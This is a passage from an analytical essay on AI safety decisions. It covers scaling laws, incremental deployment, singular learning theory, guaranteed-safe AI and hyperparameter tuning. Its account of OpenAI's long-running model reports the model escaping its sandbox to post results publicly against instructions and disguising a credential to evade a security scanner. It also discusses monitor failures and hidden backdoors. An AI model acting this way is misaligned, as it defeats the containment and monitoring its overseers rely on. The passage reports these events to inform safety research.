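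Research on how networks learn offers another reason to expect continuity. The essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* describes a hypothesis from Max Tegmark's group that networks acquire abilities in discrete pieces, usually the most useful first. The hypothesis also holds that the benefits of these pieces follow a power law, which would explain why the loss does too. If so, a sudden late jump is unlikely, because any small set of pieces that made a model generally intelligent would be so useful that the model would learn them earlier. The essay treats the hypothesis as plausible but unconfirmed, and notes that other researchers dispute findings of this kind.

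### Laws before explanations

The strongest support for the second premise comes from pretraining, where scaling laws have held across many orders of magnitude. Simon and colleagues include them among the "simple empirical laws" of deep learning, which they compare to Ohm's law as well as Kepler's laws. Engineers used Ohm's law, which relates the current in a wire to the voltage across it, long before anyone discovered the electron.

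Another of their examples is a regularity that was later partly explained. The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most as the parameters change. When researchers trained typical networks with a learning rate *η*, using the whole dataset for every update, sharpness rose and then levelled off near 2/*η*, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. In a simple bowl-shaped valley with curvature *s*, each update multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηs*. Once *s* exceeds 2/*η*, this factor is below −1, so each update overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

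Researchers described the plateau in 2021, and within about a year others had a general account of why the training of real networks stays there instead of diverging. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The theory also does not fully cover training methods that base each update on a small part of the data, which developers use for large language models.

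Simon and colleagues caution that most large-scale statistics of a network don't obey a simple and general law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Their examples concern loss, sharpness and the structure inside networks, not how often a model deceives people or exceeds its authority, so a developer can't assume that such behaviour will change as regularly as loss does.

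They also argue for having a theory. They base their claim that partial knowledge is already useful on "local theories", which explain small pieces of the technology. One such theory helps developers transfer learning rates from small models to large ones, though it doesn't explain the large model as a whole.

On safety, they mostly describe what a mature theory could contribute. It could identify which variables matter, which would help regulators, who find it hard to govern a technology nobody can describe clearly. It could also give interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, a firmer basis. They compare their subject to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, the field farthest from theirs. Many of the predictions safety staff need are psychological in this sense.

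They want the eventual theory to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops applying. Ohm's law fails for some components, such as diodes, and engineers can't learn that from the equation alone. Small steps partly substitute for knowing such limits in advance, because a developer who moves only a short distance past the last measurement faces smaller consequences when a regularity stops holding.

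### A science of deep learning for safety

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, want to look for regularities that bear directly on safety. They would start with a phenomenon such as a model learning to add two-digit numbers, find out which networks learn it and when, and examine the internal mechanism. They would then form a testable hypothesis and try hard to refute it before applying it more widely. One test of success would be whether they could use a network's size, data, compute and training settings to predict whether it would acquire a given property. The hypothesis could be in words instead of equations, as long as it predicted well. Since current understanding is poor, they would accept decent educated guesses at first.

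Part of their motivation is that testing alone could fail. Suppose one model is not deceptive but a model a hundred times larger would be. The larger model might pass every behavioural test and misbehave only after release. If researchers knew which training conditions produce deception, they could expect the problem before testing for it.

One critic called understanding why deep learning works one of the least useful areas alignment researchers could choose. Researchers in several academic fields are already working on the question, and it remains open, which suggests that it is neither neglected nor easy. The answer might also help people build stronger models. For example, a researcher might discover that only part of a component matters, remove the rest, and scale up the improved design. Another commenter replied that understanding is badly neglected because training works so well without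 it.

The criticism about difficulty applies more to a complete theory than to a few usable regularities. The criticism about stronger models is a more serious problem for the small-steps view, because discoveries that speed up progress also make the steps larger or leave less time between them.

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* defends the agenda as a compromise. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when AI capabilities advance quickly and the methods that kept earlier systems aligned stop working. Some researchers prepare for this by studying ideal rational agents, assuming almost nothing about how people will build them. The essay argues that this work assumes too little to make progress, and that work tied to today's language models may assume too much. Future systems will probably still be neural networks, so a general regularity of neural networks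 could still apply to them even if particular alignment techniques did not.

A reader of the essay objected that an aligned neural network might write a successor of a different kind, such as a hand-coded search program. Regularities observed in neural networks might then stop applying just when the most capable system came into use.

### Testing in place of understanding

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen describes how developers manage without a theory by relying on operational rigour, which means building systems that perform reliably, through testing, monitoring and sturdy design. He distinguishes this from conceptual rigour, which means clear terms, and epistemic rigour, which means well-founded scientific knowledge. Aircraft engineers test systems whose physics they understand well, but in AI, Nguyen writes, operational rigour "is not derived from prior understanding;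 it substitutes for it".

Doctors can get reliable results from treatments they only partly understand. AI developers have an advantage over doctors, because they can repeat experiments quickly and train directly on the measures they use to judge success. Nguyen thinks this advantage helps explain why capabilities have advanced so fast with so little theory.

The loop works only if the measure reflects what people care about. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, because they had partly learned to recognise the background. Training on a measure can also make the measure less trustworthy. For example, chat models trained on people's approval may start agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth.

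Nguyen expects operational rigour to go a long way towards more general AI, but he gives it lower priority for alignment. Developers need to know whether a system has adopted the intended goals beyond its training conditions, and he thinks good benchmark results are not enough to show this. He also finds that most of deep learning's predictable regularities apply only within closely related settings. This is less of a problem for developers who take small steps, provided they can tell when a new system falls outside the settings they know.

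### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a detailed example of this approach. The company had built a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. When OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

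In one case, people had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. It found a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and used it to post them on a public website, following the instructions of the public project it was working on. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner while trying to recover other systems' private solutions. Individual steps in these sequences could look acceptable even when the outcome was unacceptable.

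OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop a session, and it gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

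These events give some support to the premise that errors show up early and do little harm. Few people had access to the model, and OpenAI was watching it and could switch it off. However, OpenAI could not undo everything. It quickly withdrew the public post, but other participants in the project had already seen it and went on to use the method in their own entries. Revealing a useful training technique did no great damage, but revealing secret or dangerous information might have.

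The case also supports the premise that corrections help, but less firmly. OpenAI says that improving its models on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but this is its own account and it gives no failure rates. The replay tested situations where OpenAI already knew the model could misbehave, so it gives little evidence about new kinds of failure.

The first two premises hold up less well. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, so extrapolating from them would have suggested that this one would stop too. Instead, it kept trying, and in the public post case it found a weakness after about an hour. A modest change in persistence can have a large effect. Suppose that each attempt to get around a restriction has an independent 1% chance of success. A model that gives up after three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, while one that makes 200 succeeds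 87% of the time. Developers who had measured only successful escapes would have had almost no warning, but measuring how many attempts each model made might have given them some.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must combine testing with monitoring and the ability to pause. Developers then don't need to foresee every failure, but they do need to be confident that the failures they miss will stay small until somebody notices. This requires reliable monitoring and containment even when predictions of behaviour are unreliable.

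### When small steps are not enough

People who hold this view accept that it has limits, most clearly when progress comes in large jumps. Google DeepMind's plan can leave aside arbitrarily capable systems only because it assumes progress is continuous, and OpenAI's case for learning from the current system also depends on progress being continuous. OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are useful but "not definitive" for new ones. A change of training method can therefore be a large step even when the increase in compute is small.

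Delayed effects would keep developers from correcting an error before they take the next step. OpenAI's list of possible failures includes rising inequality and shifts in social norms, which could take years to become clear. If a harm takes a year to appear and a company releases a model every three months, the company will have released at least three more models before it learns that the first was a mistake. A model that behaves well until it has more freedom would create a similar delay.

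Irreversible harm is the hardest case for this view. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, has a decent chance of causing human extinction, companies should wait to build it until they know how to do so without causing extinction. Nobody could learn from a deployment that killed everyone. Smaller steps may reduce the risk of each release, but they also mean more releases. If ten releases each have an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

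Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's statement because it seemed to subtly favour releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. By the cost-loss rule, much weaker evidence can justify holding a model back when the possible loss is large.

OpenAI accepts that the risks of a model may one day outweigh its benefits. It might then confine the model to secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools the model helped develop. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment research blog, goes further and rules out deploying superintelligent systems that people cannot robustly align and control. MIRI and OpenAI therefore agree that learning by deployment must stop at some point. But if progress is as continuous as OpenAI expects, each model may look too much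 like the one before it for developers to tell that they have reached that point.

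## The view that high-stakes decisions need an explanation

A third view is that when failure would be severe, no number of measurements can support a decision without an explanation of the mechanism behind them. Measurements can't show where a regularity stops holding, because two different mechanisms may produce the same results under the measured conditions and different results elsewhere. Developers who rely on small steps assume that the mechanism behind a regularity will keep working, and only an explanation of that mechanism can justify the assumption.

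People who hold this view can accept that most regularities of training are dependable. They argue that a regularity can still fail suddenly after a long record of success, and that severe failures are most likely in unusual conditions, where there is the least evidence. If going past a regularity's limit could cause an irreversible disaster, a developer can't find the limit by experiment.

### Equal scores, different rules

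An experiment with parentheses shows how this can happen. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers trained networks to judge whether a string such as (()) is correctly formed. Two rules fit all one million training examples. The "Equal-Count" rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses. The "Nested" rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The rules disagree about strings such as )(, so the researchers kept these out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test.

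In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 networks on data of this kind. Most learned something close to Equal-Count, and some learned something close to Nested. Counting Nested as correct, the networks averaged 31% accuracy on the held-out strings. More tests on ordinary strings could not have separated the two groups, because both rules give the right answer on all of them.

Grammar tasks can produce a similar split. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes 30 training runs that differed only in their starting parameters and the order of the data. Training was stable on familiar kinds of sentences, but accuracy on unfamiliar kinds swung widely during training and varied from run to run.

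Testing the string `)(` would have exposed Equal-Count immediately, without any theory, though the tester would have had to know that order mattered. That is easy with two candidate rules, but a large language model could differ from what its developers intended in more ways than anyone can list. With an explanation of what the model had learned, testers would know which inputs to try.

### From data to structure to behaviour

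Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) build a general argument on cases like these in *You Are What You Eat*. Training data shapes a network's internal structure (the algorithms and representations it develops), which determines how the network generalises, or behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. Most alignment methods change the training data by adding example answers, people's preferences or written principles. Developers therefore control behaviour indirectly, through two links that nobody understands well.

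They compare developers to industrial chemists, who adjust ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. Scaling laws similarly let developers hit a target loss, but chemists know far more in advance about their product's properties.

Better data might not solve the problem. Suppose the training data specified human values so completely that the intended behaviour fitted it better than any other. Those values would still involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that ignored some of them could be much simpler for a network to learn. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training might settle on the shortcut even though it fits the data slightly worse.

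### What singular learning theory proposes

Their reason comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The theory starts from the fact that many different parameter settings can make a network do exactly the same thing. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and its output depends only on their sum. Raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the output, so the model effectively has only one parameter.

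The learning coefficient, λ, measures this slack. Around a given solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as

$$\text{volume} \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

If the data determine all *d* parameters of an ordinary model, λ is *d*/2. It would be 1 for such a model with two parameters, but it is 1/2 for the model that uses only *u* + *v*. A low λ means that many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well, and in this sense the solution is simple.

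The theory describes an idealised learner that uses Bayes' rule to move probability towards parameter settings that predict the data well. After *n* examples, and leaving out smaller terms, this learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where *L* is the solution's loss. Suppose a shortcut has a loss 0.001 higher than the intended solution but a λ that is 50 lower. The learner prefers the shortcut until *n*/ln *n* reaches 50,000, which takes about 670,000 examples. After that it prefers the intended solution, because the loss term grows faster than the complexity term.

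Developers don't train real networks by Bayes' rule, and the claim that ordinary training favours solutions similar to those Bayes' rule would favour is still a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one supporting experiment, in which small networks first approached a simple general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the data.

Wang and Murfet tested the hypothesis by trying to choose which parenthesis rule a network would learn. They estimated how different training examples would change each rule's λ, then added examples that should make Nested more complex. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned Equal-Count, and average accuracy on the held-out strings fell to 0.4%. The result is impressive because the two rules agreed on every added example.

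Their attempt to push networks the other way had less clear results. They added examples meant to make Equal-Count more complex, but λ fell for both rules, and more for Nested. Average accuracy rose to 49.7%, as they had hoped, but not for the reason they intended. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for changes of this size. The theory did not specify beforehand how large a change it could handle, and people want an explanation to provide that kind of limit.

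Evidence from larger models is weaker. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studied 144 components of a billion-parameter language model at 154 points in its training. It compared changes in the curvature of the loss around each component with changes in how much the model relied on that component to match brackets. The median correlation was 0.51, and much of it came from a trend shared across the whole model. A developer could use such a measurement to detect that something was changing, but it would be a poor guide to which component was responsible.

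In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025), who helped write *You Are What You Eat*, says the theory solves the problem of generalisation for the idealised learner when new inputs resemble the training data and there are enough examples. The learner's expected extra loss is then about λ/*n*. For small changes in the data, researchers can estimate a "susceptibility", the rate at which some property of the model changes as the data does. Large changes remain an open problem. Hoogland hopes that a few more correction terms will be enough, as they often are in physics, but admits that this would take some luck.

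### Steam boilers and the case for testing

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that theory becomes critical when people push a technology far outside its normal conditions. Their examples are nuclear power and the steam engine. Engineers improved the steam engine by tinkering until high pressures began to cause fatal accidents. They are responding to the view that theory is unnecessary because developers have built today's models with almost none.

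Hoogland describes an 1817 boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich that killed 10 people. A parliamentary committee recommended building boilers from wrought iron instead of cast iron, fitting safety valves and testing boilers under pressure. It also called for research, and a theory of heat followed some decades later. Hoogland sees AI at a similar stage, with guardrails in place of safety valves and tests for dangerous capabilities in place of pressure tests.

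The story also supports the opposing view. The committee's practical remedies came decades before the theory, so engineers evidently did not need thermodynamics to see how to make a boiler less dangerous. However, Hoogland gives no accident rates that would show how much the remedies or the theory contributed to safety.

They did need to know that too much pressure bursts boilers. Suppose an inspector tests a boiler at three times its working pressure and fits a valve that opens just above working pressure. A boiler that holds at the higher pressure should also hold at lower ones, so one test covers the whole working range. The valve keeps the boiler within that range, and repeated tests can catch corrosion. Knowing that too much pressure bursts boilers is only a partial explanation, but it is enough to determine where the test result applies.

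Nobody has found a quantity that plays the same role for a language model as pressure does for a boiler. A model that withstands a sophisticated attack may fail against a crude one of a different kind, so passing a hard test doesn't guarantee that it will pass easier ones. The boiler case therefore weakens the demand for a complete theory, but not the more modest demand that developers know what causes the dangerous failure and have some way to limit it.

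Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use bridges to make a similar case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Citing earlier work, they write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspection probably also helped. Still, an industry in which a quarter of products failed would be a poor model for releasing AI systems whose failures might be irreversible.

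Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the view that neural networks are too complicated to understand, and that effort should go into guardrails and policy instead. They point out that interpretability researchers have already found meaningful structure in large models, and that larger models might be easier to interpret. But they accept that understanding models well enough for safety may not be achievable. If it isn't, requiring an explanation becomes a reason to hold some systems back indefinitely or to rely on containment.

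### Institutions that cannot check the claims

Some alignment researchers extend the argument to institutions by imagining a regulator that decides which companies may build more powerful systems. One company reports that its model rarely says anything offensive, another has tests showing that its model can't yet deceive people, and another plans to have AI systems solve the safety problem. Without an established science, officials can't tell which of these claims is relevant to the danger. Nobody may understand the systems well enough to go ahead, but no company has an incentive to say so. Officials would then have to keep refusing wealthy and influential applicants without being able to say exactly what was missing.

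If the science of AI were mature, research teams could write small programs by hand that did part of what trained networks do, and could predict a network's odd failures before anyone saw them. Several teams with such track records might then develop competing theories, and officials could follow the scientific consensus as it formed. The researchers who make this argument think AI is so far from this stage that they would prefer to stop building more capable systems.

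Officials can make a decision without a theory when they can test the outcomes directly, as in a controlled trial of a medicine, but nobody can run such a trial when the outcome is a catastrophe.

Even a good theory could fail in such a case. The same researchers note that Newton's mechanics predicted very accurately but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. A theory of AI might likewise pass every laboratory test and fail when a system first had the power to do great harm. An explanation is better evidence about new conditions than an unexplained regularity, but people will have tested it only under earlier conditions.

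### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of the most dangerous systems should supply a quantitative guarantee that others can check. They argue that testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its precautions within a day. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

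The guarantee has three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. If a full proof is impossible, the verifier might produce an upper bound on the probability of harm.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second. Its specification is that it must never be moving when it touches a person. The world model includes the assumption that people in the warehouse walk no faster than 2 metres per second. While the robot stops, it travels at most 0.5 metres and a person travels at most 1 metre. If it brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres, it will always be stationary by the time they touch.

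This guarantee holds even if nobody understands the neural network that plans the robot's route, provided that a simple and reliable controller can override the network. But it depends on the world model. Someone running at 5 metres per second would cover 2.5 metres before the robot stopped, and the proof would not apply to what happened next. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to overstate a system's possible effects wherever they can.

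A world model for a general-purpose chatbot would have to cover what millions of people might do with its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. Their approach is most convincing for systems with narrow tasks and physical limits, but safety researchers worry most about decisions involving general-purpose systems.

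### Why a theory of averages might not be enough

A successful theory of training might still not justify releasing a model. Simon and colleagues' programme mainly aims to predict the average case, and singular learning theory's estimate of λ/*n* is also an average, so neither would bound the worst case. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from interpretability, and whether an answer is dishonest is such a question.

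*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that safety arguments about average behaviour "do not provide high assurance" if an attacker can push a model into rare, unsafe states. It gives the example of prover-estimator debate, a proposed training method in which one AI system defends an answer and another judges how likely the first system's claims are to be true. Theorists can show, under certain assumptions, that such a method produces honest behaviour in all but a fraction ε of cases, but those remaining cases might be the ones that matter most.

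This objection is weaker when harm builds up from many small errors, as with slightly biased medical advice, because the average error then reflects most of the harm. It is very strong when one error could be catastrophic. Hoogland's 2025 post *SLT for AI Safety* concedes that progress on the theory "would not be enough to guarantee safety on its own".

### Results that would reduce the evidence needed

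It would be valuable to have a result that connects tests in some conditions to behaviour in a wider range. For the parenthesis networks, this might be a proof that any network with a certain measurable property must have learned Nested. If a network had that property and passed tests on ordinary strings, this would then be evidence about how it handles untested strings. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a rigorous theory of generalisation might make such results possible. So far, singular learning theory provides them only for the idealised learner on familiar data, with approximations for small changes.

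An explanation could also show that two safeguards fail independently, which would greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose two monitors each miss at most one dangerous action in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same action at most once in a million. Showing that each monitor is that good takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, or 6,000 for the pair, while testing the two together to show a one-in-a-million miss rate would take about 3 million. Engineers can sometimes defend the assumption of independence for sensors that work on different physical principles. It is much harder to defend for two neural networks. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that networks with different designs often learn similar representations, so two monitors might miss the same attacks.

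A theoretical limit on the damage would also help, because under the cost-loss rule developers need less evidence that failures are rare when the possible loss is smaller. The warehouse robot has such a limit if its motor is too weak to injure anyone. AISI asks whether theorists can calculate the largest harm an AI system's mistakes could cause, given assumptions about an attacker's power, and says it knows of no previous work on this question.

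## Choosing training hyperparameters

A poor choice of hyperparameter usually wastes only computing time or some performance, so by the cost-loss rule a developer can act on much weaker evidence than the other three decisions require. Near the best setting, even a sizeable error also adds little to the model's loss. A developer needs stronger evidence for settings that change how a model behaves without changing its loss much.

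### What a wrong learning rate costs

Final loss changes little when the learning rate is slightly off its best value. Near that value, the extra loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the extra loss to a quarter. Researchers measure the error as a ratio, so doubling the best rate and halving it count as equal errors.

Fong, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Dobb*, measured the penalty while developing a new optimizer, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. They trained language models of 62 million to 354 million parameters at learning rates spaced a factor of √2 apart, and fitted

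$$L = L^{*} + 0.0023\,j^{2}$$

*L\** is the lowest loss a model of that size can reach, and *j* is the number of factor-of-√2 steps between the chosen rate and the best one. The best rate for the 354-million-parameter model was about 0.0033. Using 0.0066, which is two steps away, would raise the loss by 0.0023 × 4, or about 0.009. An error of one step would raise it by about 0.002, which is less than the typical variation of 0.003 between runs with different random seeds.

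A penalty of 0.009 can still be expensive in a large run. The refitted scaling law implies that, if the penalty applied to Chinchilla, the developer would need about 40% more computation to make up for it, compared with 9% for the one-step error. Companies therefore have a good commercial reason to tune carefully, but the harm is wasted money.

Fong and colleagues found that the square rule holds only within about a factor of two of the best learning rate. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports that loss rises faster when the rate is too low than when it is too high, so a cubic curve fits better. In other set-ups, loss rises steeply when the rate is too high. In one experiment in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), raising the rate from its best value of 0.016 to 0.020 added 0.023 to the loss of an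 eight-layer model. That is more than 20 times what Fong and colleagues' formula would give for a 25% error, though the optimizers were different. A developer therefore can't assume that a penalty measured with one optimizer applies to another.

Finding the level part of the curve doesn't take many runs. The same paper estimated the best rate from different subsets of its eight trial runs. In the worst case with five runs, the estimated rate was off by 4.1% and the estimated lowest achievable loss by 0.04%.

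### Why a ranking is enough

To choose between two learning rates, a developer only needs to predict which one will work better. Rates that perform almost equally well are the hardest to rank, but choosing the wrong one barely affects the loss. When Fong and colleagues repeated their 62-million-parameter runs with a second random seed, the best rate moved by one step. At 124 million parameters, the two best rates differed by less than 0.001 in loss.

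Serious mistakes usually show up during training. If the learning rate is far too high, the loss jumps or grows without limit, and the developer can return to a saved copy of the model, lower the rate and continue. Mild mistakes are harder to notice, because a rate that is slightly too low still gives a smooth curve that ends higher than it could have. The loss partway through training is also an unreliable guide, because most developers lower the learning rate as training goes on, and how far they lower it affects which starting rate works best. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that lower peak rates looked better when each run ended at a tenth of its peak than when every run ended at the same very small rate. To catch these errors, the developer needs smaller comparison runs or a prediction of the final loss.

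### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers can reuse settings tuned on small models in two ways. The first is to design the network and its training rules so that the best settings stay the same at every size. The best-known version is the Maximal Update Parametrization, or muP.

muP solves a problem caused by width, the number of artificial neurons in each layer. With common optimizers, each update moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate. Each neuron adds up signals from every neuron in the previous layer, so if that layer is 64 times as wide, the same movement in each parameter can change the neuron's output by up to 64 times as much. muP divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the width, which keeps the change in output about the same. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu et al., 2022) showed that the best learning rate for a network of width 128 was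 also the best for one of width 8,192 under muP, but not under the standard rules.

muP is a rare case in which theory guides an everyday training decision, but the theory is incomplete. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths dates from 2026 and covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. Practice has exposed other gaps. *u-μP* (2024) reports that the original demonstration used a constant learning rate and many passes over the same text, which made transfer look better than it was. In a more typical set-up, the best settings drifted as networks got wider. Two changes restored the transfer: removing the adjustable parameters from the normalization layers, and separating weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, from the learning rate. *How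 to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research suggesting that muP helps mainly in the early part of training unless developers also adjust weight decay.

The learning rate needs a separate correction for depth. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* found that the best rate fell from 0.016 with 8 layers to 0.008 with 24, but stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 when rescaled for depth. Without the full set of corrections, a rate tuned on the smallest model worked less and less well as models grew, and at the largest size an established method could have reached the same loss with 70% of the computation. The established method would have needed 1.58 times as much computation to match the fully corrected one.

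The other way to carry settings up is to fit a law for the best setting itself. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million GPU-hours, and found

$$\text{learning rate} = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307} \qquad \text{batch size} = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

where *N* and *D* are parameters and training tokens, as before, and batch size is the number of tokens in each update. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues kept that combination out of the fit, then trained 120 models at it with different settings. The law's choice came within 0.09% of the lowest loss they found. Four formulas from earlier research gave losses between 0.4% and 1% above the lowest.

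Scaling laws for the learning rate can disagree badly and still be useful. If a developer has ten times as much data, Li and colleagues' law roughly doubles the learning rate, while the law in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* roughly halves it. Part of the difference is that Li and colleagues also increase the batch size, by a factor of 3.7, and larger batches call for higher rates. Adjusting the second law for the larger batch, using that paper's own measurements, leaves the learning rate about the same, so the two laws then differ by a factor of two. The rest may come from the different optimizers and schedules. Fong and colleagues estimate that a twofold error in the learning rate adds about 0.009 to the loss.

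Fong and colleagues' own law illustrates how imprecise a forecast can be and still be useful. They estimated that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 0.140, with a 95% interval for the exponent from 0.051 to 0.224. The ends of that interval differ by more than a factor of four, but for a model with 1.56 billion parameters they give similar rates, 0.0030 and 0.0024. The team used 0.0025, which would add less than 0.001 to the loss if the best rate were at either end and the penalty for missing it were the same as in their small models. They warn that the law describes their own training recipe and can't separate the effect of model size from that of longer training. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, report laws that extrapolate much further, up to 80 times in training length and 70 times in model size.

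### How small the experiments can be

Lourie and colleagues asked why researchers so often find scaling laws unreliable in small models. They fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 million and 134 million to guide their decisions, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they picked configurations at random, varying the learning rate (from 0.00001 to 0.1), batch size, weight decay and four other settings.

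The researchers saw no scaling law with only four configurations per size, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit reliably. A law appeared at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and they got an accurate one only with 256. Other debated choices, such as which parameters to count, made little difference. A scaling law describes the best loss at each size, and a short search often fails to find that loss, so poor tuning can make the law seem absent.

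Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, a researcher needs 37 random tries for a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration at the smaller size, but only 10 at the larger. However, 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard. At about four characters per token, it is a difference of nearly 0.3 in the loss per token, or around 30 times the increase from doubling the learning rate in Fong and colleagues' experiments. The result is therefore good evidence that a rough search works better in larger models, but weaker evidence about precise tuning.

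Lourie and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that a learning rate tuned on a small model can become worse as models grow, although the two seem to conflict. They compared each configuration with the best one at the same size, so their result means that a wider range of settings comes close to the best in larger models. That range can also shift, so a rate tuned on a small model may fall outside it.

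Small models take little enough compute to tune thoroughly. If data grows in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million. A search of 256 configurations at 34 million parameters therefore takes a quarter of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

Predicting the loss of a much larger model remained difficult. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, largely because the loss that no amount of scale can remove is hard to estimate from small models. Even when that part of the loss is known, their formula implies that if the measured loss at 34 million parameters is 1% too high, the prediction will be 1.6% too high at 268 million and 3.7% too high at about 35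 billion.

Extrapolation can also change which option ranks best. When researchers compared two positions for normalization layers, the predicted winner for very large models depended on whether they assumed that both designs had the same lowest possible loss. The newer position stayed ahead under that assumption, but if each design had its own lowest loss, the older position, after each block's main operations, appeared to win eventually. The researchers chose the newer position because it did better near the scales they had measured and was easier to tune. They had searched without success for a formula that consistently predicts how the effects of all the settings change with size, but they didn't need one for this decision.

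### A law that was wrong for two years

Kaplan's team made a far more expensive mistake than a poor learning rate when it estimated how to divide computation between model size and data. Hoffmann's team reached a different answer and blamed the earlier team's learning-rate schedule. Later research, which Lourie and colleagues summarize, traced the difference to several choices: whether to count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, how long to warm up the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to retune the settings at each model size. These choices affect small models most, so modest errors in small experiments skewed the earlier team's scaling law, which developers then followed to models thousands of times larger.

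Under the refitted scaling law, a model with Chinchilla's proportions could match a model with Gopher's proportions trained on Chinchilla's compute budget, while using roughly half the computation or a little more.

This mistake was also harder to see than a bad learning rate. An oversized model trains smoothly and its loss falls about as developers expect, so they can't tell from the loss curve that a smaller model trained on more data would have done better. Researchers discovered the error only by training hundreds of models with different ratios of model size to training data.

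### Settings that affect behaviour more than loss

Some hyperparameters have effects that barely show in the loss, so someone watching only the loss can miss them. A harmless example comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Developers usually penalize the model for overusing some experts, and they must choose the size of the penalty. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* compared penalties of 0.001 and 0.1. The best losses were nearly identical, at 2.334 and 2.332, but the busiest expert handled 85% more than an equal share of tokens with the small penalty and only 9% more with the large one.

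The same problem matters more when developers train a model on human preferences. They often use a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and must decide how hard to optimize against it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. They then either selected the language model's answers that scored best on a proxy or trained the model to produce answers that scored well. With more optimization, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

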